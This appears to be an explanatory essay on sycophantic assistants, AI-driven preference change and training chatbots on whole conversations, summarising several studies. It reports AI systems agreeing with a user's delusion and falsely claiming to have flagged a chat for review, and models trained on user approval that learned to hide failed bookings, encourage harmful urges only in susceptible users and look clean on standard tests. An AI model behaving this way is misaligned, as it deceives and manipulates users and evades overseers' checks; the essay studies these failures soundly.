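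They think these figures are probably a lower bound, because most people who regret a decision do not return to the chat to say so. But the figures could also be too high. If the classifier wrongly flagged one harmless conversation in 2,000, that alone would produce a rate of 0.05%. The figures show that such cases probably occur, but are too uncertain to establish how often.

### Approval and the trend over time

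Sharma and colleagues analysed more than 500,000 Claude.ai conversations in which users had given a reply a thumbs up or thumbs down. Conversations with moderate or severe disempowerment potential of any kind received a higher share of thumbs up than average. The share fell below average when users showed signs of having acted against their values, but stayed above average when they had adopted a false belief, perhaps because they did not know they had been misled.

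This is a problem for training on human judgements, which rewards whatever people approve of at the time. Sharma and colleagues tested a reward model that Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless replies. They wrote 360 prompts that invited the assistant to take over the user's judgement, generated 32 replies to each, and used the reward model to select the best. Selecting more strongly for high scores barely changed the share of disempowering replies. The reward model therefore did not favour such replies, as users appeared to, but it did not penalise them either.

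In the feedback data, moderate and severe potential became more common between late 2024 and late 2025, with a sharp rise around June 2025. The feedback also shifted towards riskier subjects, but the rate rose within those subjects too. The rise came soon after the release of Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4, but it was gradual, and the researchers could not separate the effect of new models from changes in who gave feedback or how willing users were to discuss personal problems. The trend therefore does not establish that Claude became more harmful. For example, as models made fewer basic errors, complaints about those errors may have fallen, leaving personal conversations as a larger share of the feedback.

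### Three weeks with an agreeable assistant

Experiments can separate the effect of a system from differences between its users. In *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 1,364 adults in the United States to an agreeable, neutral or challenging version of GPT-4o, or to a group that used no assistant. Those with an assistant had 12 conversations over three weeks about personal matters, such as whether to end a friendship. The researchers chose topics where the user might be about to do something unwise, so that agreeing with the user could do harm.

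Over the three weeks, people who used the agreeable assistant rated their satisfaction with real-world social interactions 5.51 out of 7 on average, compared with 5.70 for those who used the neutral one. The difference is a fifth of a standard deviation ($d=0.20$). If ratings follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen user of the neutral assistant would be more satisfied than a randomly chosen user of the agreeable one about 56% of the time. The agreeable assistant also narrowed the gap between people's inclination to ask friends and family for advice and their inclination to ask the AI by 0.37 points on a 7-point scale ($d=0.19$).

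The two groups spent about the same amount of time with other people ($d=-0.03$) and did not differ significantly in intellectual humility or in how well they felt other people understood them. Satisfaction was an exploratory measure rather than one of the study's main outcomes. The drop in it is good evidence of a small effect on how people felt about human company, but not evidence that they withdrew from it.

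The experiment found no sign of a spiral. People who used the agreeable assistant were not significantly more certain of their views than those who used the neutral one, and certainty did not rise over the three weeks. But the assistant did not remember earlier conversations, so false beliefs had little chance to build up. The study therefore measures the effect of agreement on typical users, and provides little evidence about a single conversation that continues for weeks.

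### The Allan Brooks transcripts

In May 2025, Allan Brooks, a Canadian small-business owner, had a conversation with ChatGPT that ran to more than a million words over about 300 hours. *An ex-OpenAI researcher's study of a million-word ChatGPT conversation* (Nolan, 2025) reports that Brooks had no history of mental illness but came to believe that he had discovered a powerful mathematical formula and that the fate of the world depended on him. He stopped believing this after about three weeks, with help from another chatbot, Google's Gemini.

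Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, analysed the transcripts with Brooks's permission. In *Practical tips for reducing chatbot psychosis*, Adler (2025) recounts that ChatGPT urged Brooks to warn government agencies about security flaws he believed he had found. When Brooks realised what had happened and asked to report it, ChatGPT replied that it had flagged the conversation for human review. OpenAI confirmed that ChatGPT could not do this. Brooks then wrote to OpenAI's support team, whose first personal reply explained how to change the name ChatGPT used for him.

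Adler also ran some of the conversation through classifiers that OpenAI had helped develop. According to *Ex-OpenAI researcher dissects one of ChatGPT’s delusional spirals*, in a sample of 200 messages, more than 85% of ChatGPT's messages showed "unwavering agreement" and more than 90% affirmed that Brooks was unique. Interpreting these figures requires knowing how often the classifiers flag ordinary conversations.

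Brooks's case shows that someone with no known mental illness can become convinced of a grand falsehood during a long conversation with a chatbot that keeps agreeing, and that the company's support process can fail to recognise the problem. It does not show how often this happens, or whether Brooks would have formed the same beliefs with a less agreeable system. The case also involved an old version of ChatGPT, and OpenAI told Nolan that it had since improved how ChatGPT responds to people in distress.

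Chandra and colleagues note that Brooks continued to spiral even after he came to suspect that ChatGPT was flattering him. A second source of information did help him, but the user in the model of spiralling doesn't have one.

Similar cases exist, though nobody knows how common they are. Chandra and colleagues cite almost 300 documented by the Human Line Project, a support organisation. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) examines the logs of 19 people who said, or whose families said, that using chatbots had harmed them psychologically. A language model labelled the 391,562 messages, and more than 80% of those from chatbots contained signs of sycophancy. Messages in which the user or chatbot expressed romantic interest, or the chatbot described itself as sentient, were much more common in longer conversations. Such messages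 might keep people talking, or people who talk for longer might simply exchange more of them. The researchers excluded logs without signs of delusion, so the study cannot identify what distinguishes delusional spirals from other long conversations.

### Is it paternalistic to protect users' judgement?

Ibrahim and colleagues had another 500 people try all three versions of the assistant without labels, and 54.6% chose the agreeable one, mostly because it seemed to understand them and was easy to talk to. Anthropic likewise observes that users in its study asked Claude to judge and decide for them, so they were not passively manipulated. Making an assistant less agreeable for users' own good may therefore look paternalistic, because it overrides the choices of adults.

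This objection is weak when the user wants to know the truth. People in the number task were trying to find the rule, and users who said they were being followed asked Claude, "am I crazy?" Simply agreeing defeats the purpose of asking. An honest answer gives the user evidence on both sides, and the user remains free to reject it. A preference formed over three short exchanges is also limited evidence that users consent to effects that take weeks to appear.

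The objection is stronger when no fact can settle the question. Sharma and colleagues count affirming a user's claim to be a prophet as severe reality distortion potential, but somebody has to decide where unusual faith ends and delusion begins. An assistant that argued with every sincere religious belief would be replacing the user's judgement with its own. Sharma and colleagues themselves warn that an AI that substitutes its own values for the user's can disempower them, however good its intentions. They also accept that people may reasonably choose to defer to someone else.

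The more a safeguard limits the user, the more justification it needs. Mentioning contrary evidence takes no choice away. Adler also proposes gentle prompts, which users can ignore, to end a long chat and start a new one. Refusing to continue, or passing a private conversation to a human reviewer, takes control away from the user, so it requires much better evidence of danger. Sharma and colleagues would put immediate safety ahead of a person's independence when that person is in acute crisis.

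## When the system changes what users want

Elena can check a timetable to find out whether she is wrong about a flight connection, but she has no similar way to check whether she is wrong to prefer a fishing village to a beach resort. If an assistant's suggestions gradually change which of the two she prefers, "do what the user wants" no longer sets a single standard, because it could mean what she wanted at the start, what she wants now or what she will want by the end.

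Cardiff University's *Choosing for changing selves I* considers someone who is deciding whether to have a child and expects parenthood to change their values. They could base the decision on the values they have now or on those they would have afterwards. This problem predates AI, but an assistant makes it harder because its own actions can affect which values the person ends up with.

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote et al., 2024) gives the example of Alice, who asks her assistant to help her eat healthily and to refuse any later request for unhealthy food. Later, she tells it to ignore those instructions and order fast food. In a second version, the assistant's training rewarded it for her future satisfaction, and it has learned that soothing her worries about her health satisfies her more than encouraging her to eat well. Alice ends up content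 with a diet that would have horrified her at the start.

### Learning, persuasion, habit and manipulation

Every assistant influences preferences to some extent. Kanwal and Tran review decades of research on how people form preferences. For example, people often value an option more once they have chosen it, especially if they had no strong preference before. They also favour a medical treatment more when a doctor gives its survival rate instead of its mortality rate, though the odds are the same. Since some influence is unavoidable, *Recognising the importance of preference change* (Franklin, Ashton et al., 2022) distinguishes preference change in general from permissible change and from manipulation.

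Learning changes a preference through information or experience, as when Elena drops a village because she finds out its streets are mostly steps. Persuasion uses reasons or appeals that she can recognise as such and reject. Habit formation works through repetition, without argument. Manipulation bypasses her judgement, for instance by hiding something relevant or exploiting a fear.

The boundary between informing users and persuading them is blurred. Suppose the assistant shows Elena twelve genuine photographs of a village, all taken at dawn before the crowds arrive. She learns what the village looks like, but the selection is also a form of persuasion.

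Persuasion can become manipulation when the assistant knows the user well. Elena has mentioned feeling guilty about how seldom she sees her father, and the assistant recommends an expensive hotel by telling her, truthfully, that they may not have many more trips together. A friend might say the same. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) warns that a system that knows this much about someone can choose the appeals they find hardest to resist, whereas ordinary advertising has to work on everybody. One useful test is whether Elena would object if she knew why the assistant chose that argument.

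Acquired tastes fall between habit and learning. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) points out that people sometimes practise an art form to appreciate it better. After ten evenings at the opera, Elena may have discovered something valuable in it or just got used to it, and she might not be able to tell which.

It is hard to say whether a friendly chatbot manipulates its users or only becomes a habit. It doesn't have to deceive anyone, but its designers may know that its friendliness makes people want more of it. Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, tested this effect in a randomised trial with 2,028 UK adults. Participants talked to a version of Llama-3.1-70B for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. The researchers altered the model's activations to make some versions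 cold and formal and others relationship-seeking, with jokes, simulated emotions and signs of personal interest in the user.

In the first session, participants rated the relationship-seeking versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth session, the gap had shrunk to four points. Yet after a month of use, people who had used the relationship-seeking versions scored 5.8 points higher on wanting to seek AI companionship in future. In a separate trial, a single conversation had no significant effect on this desire a month later. The relationship-seeking versions did not improve users' emotional or social health.

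The trial is good evidence that a system can make people want more of what it offers even as they enjoy it less. The effect is modest, however, and the trial compared warm models with deliberately cold ones. Kirk and colleagues estimate that for every 23 people who used a relationship-seeking version instead of a cold one, one more person came to want the AI more while liking it less. They measured wanting by how sad people felt when conversations ended. That sadness rose mainly in the last week, when participants were about to lose access, so part of the rise may be due to the study ending.

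### A reward function that can change

In an assistance game, the person's goal is hidden but fixed. Carroll and colleagues let it change, and assume that the system knows both the goal and how it changes, so that any remaining difficulty cannot come from ignorance. They call their model a dynamic-reward Markov decision process. It has five parts:

- a set of states $S$, such as which trips Elena has booked;
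- a set $\Theta$ of possible mental states $\theta$ for the person, covering preferences, beliefs and emotions;
- a set of actions $A$ for the system;
- a transition function $T(s_{t+1},\theta_{t+1}\mid s_t,\theta_t,a_t)$, which gives the probability of each next state of the world and of the person;
- a reward function $R_\theta(s_t,a_t,s_{t+1})$ for each $\theta$.

An action can therefore change both what happens and how the person values it. Carroll and colleagues call a situation normatively ambiguous if no policy is best according to every $\theta$ the person could reach.

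Suppose Elena plans trips with her assistant in ten sessions. She likes small villages, which are hard to match to her family's needs, so serving her present taste is worth 6 per session. The assistant could instead talk her into preferring package resorts at the start and then find her excellent ones. Each session would then be worth 9 by her new preferences but 3 by her old ones. Leaving her preferences alone is worth 6 per session by either standard.

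| Policy | Total by old preferences | Total by new preferences |
|---|---|---|
| Leave her preferences alone | 60 | 60 |
| Shift them at once | 30 | 90 |

There is no uncertainty here about the facts or about what Elena likes at any time, and the two standards still recommend opposite policies. Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives that a developer might use. This is what each would favour in Elena's case, if her tastes would have stayed the same without the assistant:

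| Objective | How it judges a policy | Favoured policy |
|---|---|---|
| Initial reward | By her preferences at the start | Leave |
| Real-time reward | By her preferences at each session | Shift |
| Final reward | By her preferences at the end | Shift |
| Natural shifts | By the preferences she would have had without the system | Leave |
| Constrained real-time | By her current preferences, but the system may not alter their natural course | Leave |
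| Myopic | By her current preferences, one session at a time | Shift, if the change is immediate |
| Privileged | By one set of preferences that the developer considers correct | Depends on the set |
| ParetoUD | No set of preferences may rate the policy below inaction | Leave |

Final reward is the most permissive, because it allows any influence that leaves the person pleased in the end. Under natural shifts and the constrained objective, the system does not try to help people improve their preferences, even though that is much of the point of a tutor or therapist.

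ParetoUD, short for Pareto-unambiguous desirability, allows a change only if every set of preferences rates the result at least as highly as doing nothing. It then rules out any permitted policy if another is rated higher by at least one set of preferences and lower by none. If the resorts were worth 7 per session by Elena's old preferences instead of 3, ParetoUD would allow the assistant to shift her taste. Kanwal and Tran object that it would often recommend doing nothing. Carroll and colleagues accept that it may be too cautious, and in several of their own examples inaction is the only policy it permits.

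A developer could also take a weighted average of the two standards. If the new preferences have weight $w$ and the old ones $1-w$, shifting the user's preferences is worth $90w+30(1-w)=30+60w$, and leaving them alone is still worth 60. Shifting is better if $w$ is above one half, and equal weights produce a tie. The developer then has to choose weights instead of a standard, and nothing in the model determines them.

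Some of these comparisons also assume that a point means the same to Elena before and after the change. If resorts merely made her score more generously, the real-time total of 90 would overstate the benefit of shifting her preferences. The initial-reward objective avoids this problem because it evaluates both policies using the same preferences.

### Incentives to influence, and lock-in

A system can acquire an incentive to change people's preferences without anyone intending it. Under the real-time objective, Elena's taste is another part of the environment that affects the score. Suppose a shift in her taste takes effect only after the first session, so that the first session scores 3 and each later one scores 9. Over $n$ sessions, shifting her taste scores $3+9(n-1)=9n-6$, compared with $6n$ for leaving it alone, so shifting scores higher when there are at least three sessions.

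Carroll and colleagues prove a more general result for cases with two possible sets of preferences and a change that cannot be undone. If the long-run average reward after the change is higher than the best average available without it, influencing the person becomes optimal once the system plans far enough ahead. This holds even if influencing the person lowers reward at first, because later rewards eventually outweigh the loss.

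Planning only one step ahead does not remove the incentive either. A recommender that optimizes only for the next click may choose clickbait, even though clickbait makes users distrust later recommendations. Planning further ahead would account for this loss of trust. Similarly, a system trained with standard RLHF can earn more reward by flattering or misleading whoever rates the current reply.

The incentive can also affect what people ask for. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* describes an assistant that adds up its rewards across many kinds of task and so benefits from steering its user towards requests that are easy to satisfy. The paper suggests giving such an assistant no preference between sequences of requests, but acknowledges that nobody yet knows how to engineer this at scale.

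Judging a system only by a person's initial preferences can cause lock-in, in which the system entrenches preferences that the person might otherwise have outgrown. In one of Carroll and colleagues' examples, a therapy chatbot learns what a user, Charlie, approves of while he endorses unhealthy patterns of thought. It then keeps encouraging those patterns, even if he would otherwise have come to question them. Retraining the chatbot on his latest preferences may not help, because its encouragement will have helped keep them the same.

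A system that optimises for a user's initial preferences can also change them. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, Derek wants above all to be a poet, but would hate the life once he had it. An assistant that maximises reward according to his initial preferences would push him into poetry and keep him there, however unhappy he became.

Harmful and helpful influence can have the same mathematical description. In another example, Bob strongly objects to seeing conspiracy theories, but would want to see them if he came to believe them. The same numbers could describe someone who hates exercise but would love it after a few weeks. Most people would object to an assistant that turned Bob into a conspiracy theorist, but far fewer would object to one that led someone to enjoy exercise. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) extends the problem to whole populations,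 whose values change between generations while a system's training may still reflect older ones.

### Training on simulated approval

The dynamic-reward model shows what an ideal optimiser would do. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, tested whether ordinary training would find similar strategies. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model with safety training, and repeatedly trained it on thumbs up and thumbs down from simulated users. There were four environments:

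| Environment | What earned approval | What the model learned |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy | Support for a harmful urge, such as drug use | To encourage the urge |
| Booking | No mention that the booking tool had failed | To claim success or discourage the trip |
| Advice on a risky action | The user trying it and enjoying it | To leave out the drawbacks |
| Political questions | Agreement | To endorse even extreme views |

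The harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds of training. Larger models, with up to 27 billion parameters, learned it too.

In the therapy environment, the researchers then had 98% of users give sensible feedback, while the other 2%, the susceptible users, rewarded the model for encouraging harmful urges. The model learned to use details in the users' descriptions to distinguish the two groups. For example, it encouraged drug use with the susceptible users and behaved properly with nearly everyone else. In the researchers' examples, the description implied that a susceptible user was gullible, but the result held without that cue. Standard tests of sycophancy and toxicity showed no difference from the original model, because typical prompts rarely include the cues that trigger the behaviour.

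Two fixes had limited success. Williams and colleagues mixed ordinary safety data into the training, up to 75% of the total. This barely reduced the harm in the therapy environment, but it improved the model's scores on standard tests, so the model looked safer than it was. They also used GPT-4o-mini to remove harmful conversations from the training data. This often helped, but in the booking environment the model stopped lying and instead learned to talk users out of booking, which was harder for the filter to detect.

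These experiments show that training can teach a model to exploit flawed feedback, but they don't measure how often real users give it. The researchers designed the simulated users to reward harm, and called the setup for risky actions unrealistic. Conversations lasted only one or two steps, because training over as many as ten was too unstable to be informative. Most of the environments also tested how a model wins approval, not whether it changes what people want. For example, the simulated therapy users already had the harmful urge. The advice environment comes closest to testing preference change, because its users began undecided and the model influenced what they did.

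*CharacterFlywheel* (2026) found related problems with a deployed chatbot. It reports that models trained to predict users' thumbs up were unsuitable as a direct training target. Users often gave a thumbs up at the end of a conversation, where flattery is common, and skipped it after early clarifying questions. The developers used the predictions only to help rank candidate replies, which still favours replies that users approve of, but less strongly. No study described here both trained a model on real people's reactions and measured changes in what those people wanted. Kirk and colleagues measured such changes without training a model on the reactions, and the reactions Williams and colleagues trained on did not come from real people.

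### Which changes are acceptable

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) commits the company not to let its models be used for manipulation or to undermine human autonomy. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* also commits it to optimise replies for users' benefit and not for revenue. Anthropic says that helpfulness should reflect care for the user's deeper interests, and distinguishes it from pleasing the user. These commitments address a company's motives, but Alice's assistant had no commercial motive. Its training rewarded her satisfaction, so the company would still need a rule for deciding which changes in her preferences benefit her. Researchers have proposed several such rules.

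Kanwal and Tran would allow a course of events only if the person, looking back at the end, would not strongly prefer a readily available alternative. But the system may have shaped the preferences the person judges by, so Elena would endorse her resort holidays, and Alice her fast food.

A stronger version relies on what people would want if they were better informed. This works when a preference changes through learning, but *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* points out that some changes leave a person no better informed. Elena's new taste for resorts may be no more or less informed than her old taste for villages. *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) argues that a system should follow some changes in people's moral judgements and ignore others, depending on why they happened. A later judgement might deserve more weight if the person had thought about it more carefully, but a record of their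 answers may not show whether they had.

People have preferences about how their own preferences should change, which Franklin and colleagues call preference-change preferences. Someone might welcome help in learning to enjoy exercise but refuse to let an assistant influence their politics. Asking for consent first would rule out the covert change to Elena's taste. But it does not settle what to do when Alice withdraws her earlier instruction, because she clearly consented to different things at different times. Consent also carries less weight when people cannot know what the change will be like, as with becoming a parent.

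**Limits on influence.** Kanwal and Tran propose capping how far and how fast a system may move someone's preferences away from a baseline policy $\pi_0$, such as minimal intervention. At time $t$, they measure the influence of policy $\pi$ as

$$\Delta_t=d\big(\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[\theta_t],\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}[\theta_t]\big),$$

where $d$ is a distance between the two average preference states. Each $\Delta_t$ must stay below one limit and their sum below another.

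This would slow down a system that would otherwise change people's preferences quickly, but it limits the amount of change regardless of its direction. It could rule out a conversation that persuades someone to stop smoking, yet permit slow manipulation. The formula also compares averages, so a system equally likely to push someone towards either of two opposite extremes could appear to have no influence. Kanwal and Tran also acknowledge that a baseline of no intervention is inadequate when someone's existing preferences reflect addiction or discrimination. For teaching, they suggest comparing the system with a human tutor instead.

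**Support for autonomy.** *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* proposes aligning an assistant with society's idea of a good assistant rather than with any one set of preferences. Such an assistant helps people make informed choices, does not pretend to know the best answer when a choice is hard, and lets people's values develop without manipulating them. Kanwal and Tran add that the less certain a system is about what someone wants, the more it should keep that person's options open. *The Value Change Problem (sequence)* similarly argues that AI systems should neither cause illegitimate changes in values nor prevent legitimate ones.

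This approach avoids both the covert shift and the lock-in, but someone still has to decide which changes are legitimate. Keeping options open is not neutral either, because some people want to commit themselves, as Alice did when she asked for a refusal so that she would have fewer options later.

Endorsement on reflection is the weakest of these rules on its own, because successful manipulation can satisfy it. Adding consent and a limit on influence would at least stop an assistant from quietly moving Elena towards whatever is easiest for it to supply. Kanwal and Tran suggest making requirements stricter as a system's influence grows, so a companion someone talks to every day would need stronger safeguards than a hotel search.

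Carroll and colleagues doubt that any objective will give the right answer in every case, but they are cautiously optimistic because people often help one another acceptably without a theory of changing selves. If Alice had asked a friend to refuse to order her fast food and later asked for some anyway, the friend might remind her of the earlier request and then let her decide. An assistant could do the same, but because Alice could overrule the reminder, this would favor her present wishes over her earlier request.

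## Training on whole conversations

Although training that looks ahead can give a system a reason to change what its user wants, training on one reply at a time can reward it for guessing. *CollabLLM* (Wu, Galley and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a user who asks for a function that splits a text file into words. One reply immediately supplies code that also converts everything to lower case and deletes common words, which the user never requested. Another reply first asks how the user wants the text split and how the program should handle errors.

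A language model that judged only the helpfulness of each reply preferred the reply with code, which looked more complete, to the reply that asked a question. A score for correct code gave both replies zero, since the code was wrong and the question contained no code. The question scored much higher than the code only when the score covered the next few turns, in which the user answered the question and received a working program.

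### Which turn earned the result

The result of a conversation comes at the end, so training requires estimating how much each earlier reply contributed to it, a problem called credit assignment. The simplest solution gives every reply the final score. If Elena's family likes the hotel, the assistant's question about stairs gets credit, and so does a long message about beaches that made no difference. Over thousands of conversations, the useless replies get only average scores, but learning is slow, and it slows further as more replies share a score.

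A developer can instead go back to one turn, try different replies there and see how each version of the conversation ends. This isolates the effect of that turn, but it requires simulated users because real users can't repeat a conversation. The developer can also train the model only on its last reply, whose result is immediate, but the model then learns to recover from a bad conversation and not to avoid one.

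### Scoring a reply by what follows it

CollabLLM tries out different replies at individual turns. It defines the reward for reply $m_j$ at turn $j$ as

$$\mathrm{MR}(m_j\mid h_j,g)=\mathbb{E}_{f}\big[R^*(h_j,\,m_j,\,f\mid g)\big],$$

where $h_j$ is the conversation up to and including the user's latest message, $f$ is a possible continuation, and $g$ is the user's goal, which the assistant cannot see. The score $R^*$ adds the task result to a judge model's rating of how engaging the conversation was, and subtracts a penalty for length. Training then works as follows:

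1. The assistant writes several replies to the same message.
2. GPT-4o-mini plays the user and continues the conversation from each reply for up to two more turns. It does this three times per reply.
3. The average score of the three continuations becomes the reply's reward.
4. Training makes replies with higher rewards more likely.

Scoring one reply therefore takes up to six simulated exchanges, but no human labels.

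Three samples give a noisy estimate. In the earlier hotel example, asking about stairs led to a total of 20 points. Suppose half the hotels on the assistant's list have lifts, so that listing them leads to 23 points half the time and 15 otherwise. Listing averages 19 points, so asking is better, but with three samples listing still scores higher half the time. The version of CollabLLM behind the paper's headline figures was trained with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which uses only which of two replies scored higher and ignores the size of the difference. Since asking and listing would each score higher half the time, DPO would learn no preference between them.

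Wu and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B on document editing, coding and mathematics, with 500 conversations for each. GPT-4o wrote the assistant's side of these conversations, so part of the improvement may come from imitating a stronger model. Later rounds used the trained model's own replies. The baselines were the original Llama and the same model with instructions to ask questions:

| Task | Original | Told to ask | CollabLLM |
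|---|---|---|---|
| Documents (similarity to a target article) | 32.2 | 35.0 | 36.8 |
| Coding problems solved | 9.3% | 11.0% | 13.0% |
| Maths problems solved | 11.0% | 12.5% | 16.5% |

The paper's headline gain of 18.5% is the average relative improvement over the model told to ask questions. The absolute gains are about two to four points, and the trained model still failed most of the coding and maths problems. The paper also reports a 46.3% gain in interactivity, but a judge model measured it, and training had rewarded a similar rating.

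The study with real people is more persuasive. Each of 201 online workers wrote a blog post, a piece of creative writing or a personal statement with one of the three assistants, over at least eight turns. Wu and colleagues report that CollabLLM raised satisfaction by 17.6%, and people finished 10.4% faster than with the original Llama. Of the participants who used CollabLLM, 56.9% rated their document at least 9 out of 10, compared with 39.3% of those who used the original. Some complained that CollabLLM asked for information they had already given.

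CollabLLM also asked some unnecessary questions in a separate test about short stories. It asked for clarification on 53% of ambiguous questions, up from 16% for the original model, but it answered only 72% of clear questions directly, down from 90%.

### Rewarding a model for waiting

In *Mitigating Lost in Multi-turn Conversation via Curriculum RL*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) train on complete simulated conversations and give one reward at the end of each. They split maths and coding problems into pieces, as Laban and colleagues did. In most training conversations, the user eventually supplies every piece, and the model earns 1 for a correct final answer and 0 otherwise. In the rest, the user withholds some pieces, and the model earns 1 only if its last reply contains the word "Abstain".

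The algorithm, GRPO, runs each problem four times and compares each run's reward with the average of the four. If one run succeeds, training makes the replies in that run more likely and those in the other three less likely. If all four fail, which happens often in long conversations, the model learns nothing from the problem. The researchers therefore start with complete problems in a single message and record the average reward. They then split the problems into two pieces, then three, up to five, adding a piece each time the average reward reaches 80% of that first average. After that, they choose the number of pieces at random.

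This training used 1,000 problems of each kind and eight A100 graphics processors, and it substantially reduced the loss in performance. When the pieces of a problem arrived one at a time, Qwen3-8B kept 75.1% of the performance it had when they were joined in one message, up from 62.6% before training. It recognised 73.4% of the time that a problem was still missing information, up from 33.5%. It also improved on database queries, which the training did not include, with accuracy in split conversations rising from 46.1% to 63.2%. A version trained to imitate Gemini 2.5 Pro kept 62.7% of its joined-message performance, barely an improvement.

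The share of problems with missing pieces turned out to matter a great deal. These are the results for the smaller Qwen3-1.7B:

| Training | Performance kept | Missing information recognised |
|---|---|---|
| None | 58.8% | 23.0% |
| No problems with missing pieces | 64.3% | 17.4% |
| 10% with missing pieces | 71.9% | 68.4% |
| 30% with missing pieces | 62.6% | 72.8% |
| 50% with missing pieces | 27.4% | 92.8% |

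When training rewarded only correct answers, the model recognised missing information less often than before. At 50%, it abstained so much that it stopped solving problems. A short calculation suggests why. Let $m$ be the share of problems with missing pieces and $c$ the model's chance of solving a complete one. If the model cannot tell the two kinds apart, answering earns $(1-m)c$ on average and abstaining earns $m$, so abstaining pays better when

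$$c<\frac{m}{1-m}.$$

With $m=0.1$, the model should answer if it can solve more than 11% of complete problems, while with $m=0.5$ it should always abstain unless it can solve all of them. A high share of incomplete problems can help a model only after it has learned to tell complete problems from incomplete ones.

Abstaining is also less useful than asking. The reward requires one word, and the simulated user moves on to the next piece whatever the model writes. An assistant that learned only to wait would not find out that Elena's father can't manage stairs, because she doesn't plan to mention it.

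### Using single-turn answers as a guide

A model usually answers better when it receives the whole problem in one message than at the end of a conversation. Two methods use the single-message answer to train the model's final answer in a conversation.

In *Breaking Contextual Inertia*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue that models fail mainly because they tend to keep following earlier reasoning even after it has become wrong. In one conversation, a model makes up the claim that insurance covers 80% of the cost of John's physical therapy. When the user later gives the hourly price, the model still subtracts the insurance and answers $600 instead of $3,000. Using GPT-4o to judge causes, they traced 70% to 90% of the errors they examined to earlier replies. That figure depends on GPT-4o's judgement, and Li, Fu and colleagues got more mixed results when they edited earlier replies.

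The method stores conversations in which a model does worse than it would with all the facts in one message, and trains only the last reply. The reward combines a check of the answer with a comparison to the original model, which they call a single-turn anchor:

$$R=R_v+\tfrac{1}{8}R_s,\qquad R_s=\Big(\prod_{t=1}^{n}\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big(y_t\mid x_{\mathrm{full}},\,y_{<t}\big)\Big)^{1/n}.$$

$R_v$ is 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise. $R_s$ measures how likely the original model would have been to write the reply $y$, token by token, if it had received the full problem $x_{\mathrm{full}}$ in one message. For a reply of two tokens with probabilities 0.9 and 0.4, $R_s$ is $\sqrt{0.36}=0.6$. A reply that deducts imaginary insurance gets a low $R_s$ because nothing in the full problem suggests the deduction.

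Training used only about 500 or 600 stored conversations per model, all about school maths. It generates new versions of only the last reply, so it doesn't have to simulate whole conversations at every step. Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy rose from 63.8% to 85.7% on maths problems given in pieces, and from 66.9% to 82.2% when the user first gave wrong figures and then corrected them. But GRPO with the same data and no anchor reached 80.3% and 83.6%, so for this model most of the improvement came from practising the last reply in difficult conversations. The anchor is more useful where no program can check the answer. In maths experiments that used the anchor as the only reward, the models did about as well as with both rewards.

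Chen, Wu and Leskovec (2026), in *Found in Conversation*, provide more detailed feedback. They first fine-tune a model on example conversations in which it waits or asks for a missing fact, then answers once it has everything. Most of the final answers are ones the model itself wrote when it received all the pieces in one message. The second stage uses two copies of the model. The student goes through the conversation piece by piece and writes its own intermediate replies. The teacher, a frozen copy of the original model, receives all the pieces together and writes the answer. Training then reduces

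$$\mathcal{L}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n}D_{\mathrm{JS}}\big(p_t^{\mathrm{teacher}}\,\|\,p_t^{\mathrm{student}}\big).$$

At each of the $n$ positions in the teacher's answer, $p_t$ is the set of probabilities a copy gives to the possible next tokens. The Jensen–Shannon divergence $D_{\mathrm{JS}}$ is zero when the two copies agree exactly and grows as they differ more. The student therefore gets a correction at every token, rather than a single reward for the whole reply.

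| Model | Joined, before | In pieces, before | In pieces, after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 60.2% | 39.2% | 60.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 71.5% | 44.7% | 71.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 85.0% | 58.9% | 78.7% |
| OLMo-2-13B | 82.2% | 54.4% | 77.1% |
| Phi-4 (14B) | 89.4% | 61.2% | 82.4% |

On 103 school maths problems, the trained models reached 92% to 100% of their original single-message accuracy, but the smallest model's accuracy on joined messages fell by 7.6 points. For Llama-3.1-8B, fine-tuning alone raised accuracy on problems in pieces to 55.6%. The second stage raised it to 60.0% with prewritten intermediate replies and to 71.7% with the model's own. Training on its own earlier replies therefore helped considerably, probably because the model has to work from those replies in use.

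Adapting the maths models to database queries and software tools took 45 to 201 more examples and at most six hours of A100 time per model. Llama-3.1-8B's score then rose from 31.4% to 62.0% on databases and from 45.0% to 84.9% on tools. Phi-4 ended up well above its original single-message score on tools, so some of the gain there came from learning the strict output format.

The papers do not compare their methods directly, and their tests differ. The anchor experiments score only the last reply, while *Found in Conversation* accepts a correct answer at any turn. The anchor method trains on corrections, and in one comparison it performed about as well as abstention rewards on average. *Found in Conversation* trains the model both to ask for missing facts and to recover from its own earlier replies. Both methods use the model's single-message ability as their standard, so neither is designed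 to help it with problems it could not already solve.

### Learning from real users' messages

Users often reveal what was wrong with a reply in their next message. Jin, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction*, looked for such messages in WildChat, a collection of over a million conversations with ChatGPT. By GPT-4o's classification, users tried again with some feedback, such as a request for more detail, in 26.5% of their messages and expressed approval in only 1.25%. After the fifth turn, they tried again with feedback in 83% of messages.

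Two methods use this material. In the first, a model rewrites its earlier reply in light of the user's next message, and DPO trains it to prefer the rewrite. The second also works when the user never replied. The model writes 64 answers to a request, and a reward model scores them using a persona, a summary of that user's preferences from past conversations. The model is then trained to prefer the best answer to the worst.

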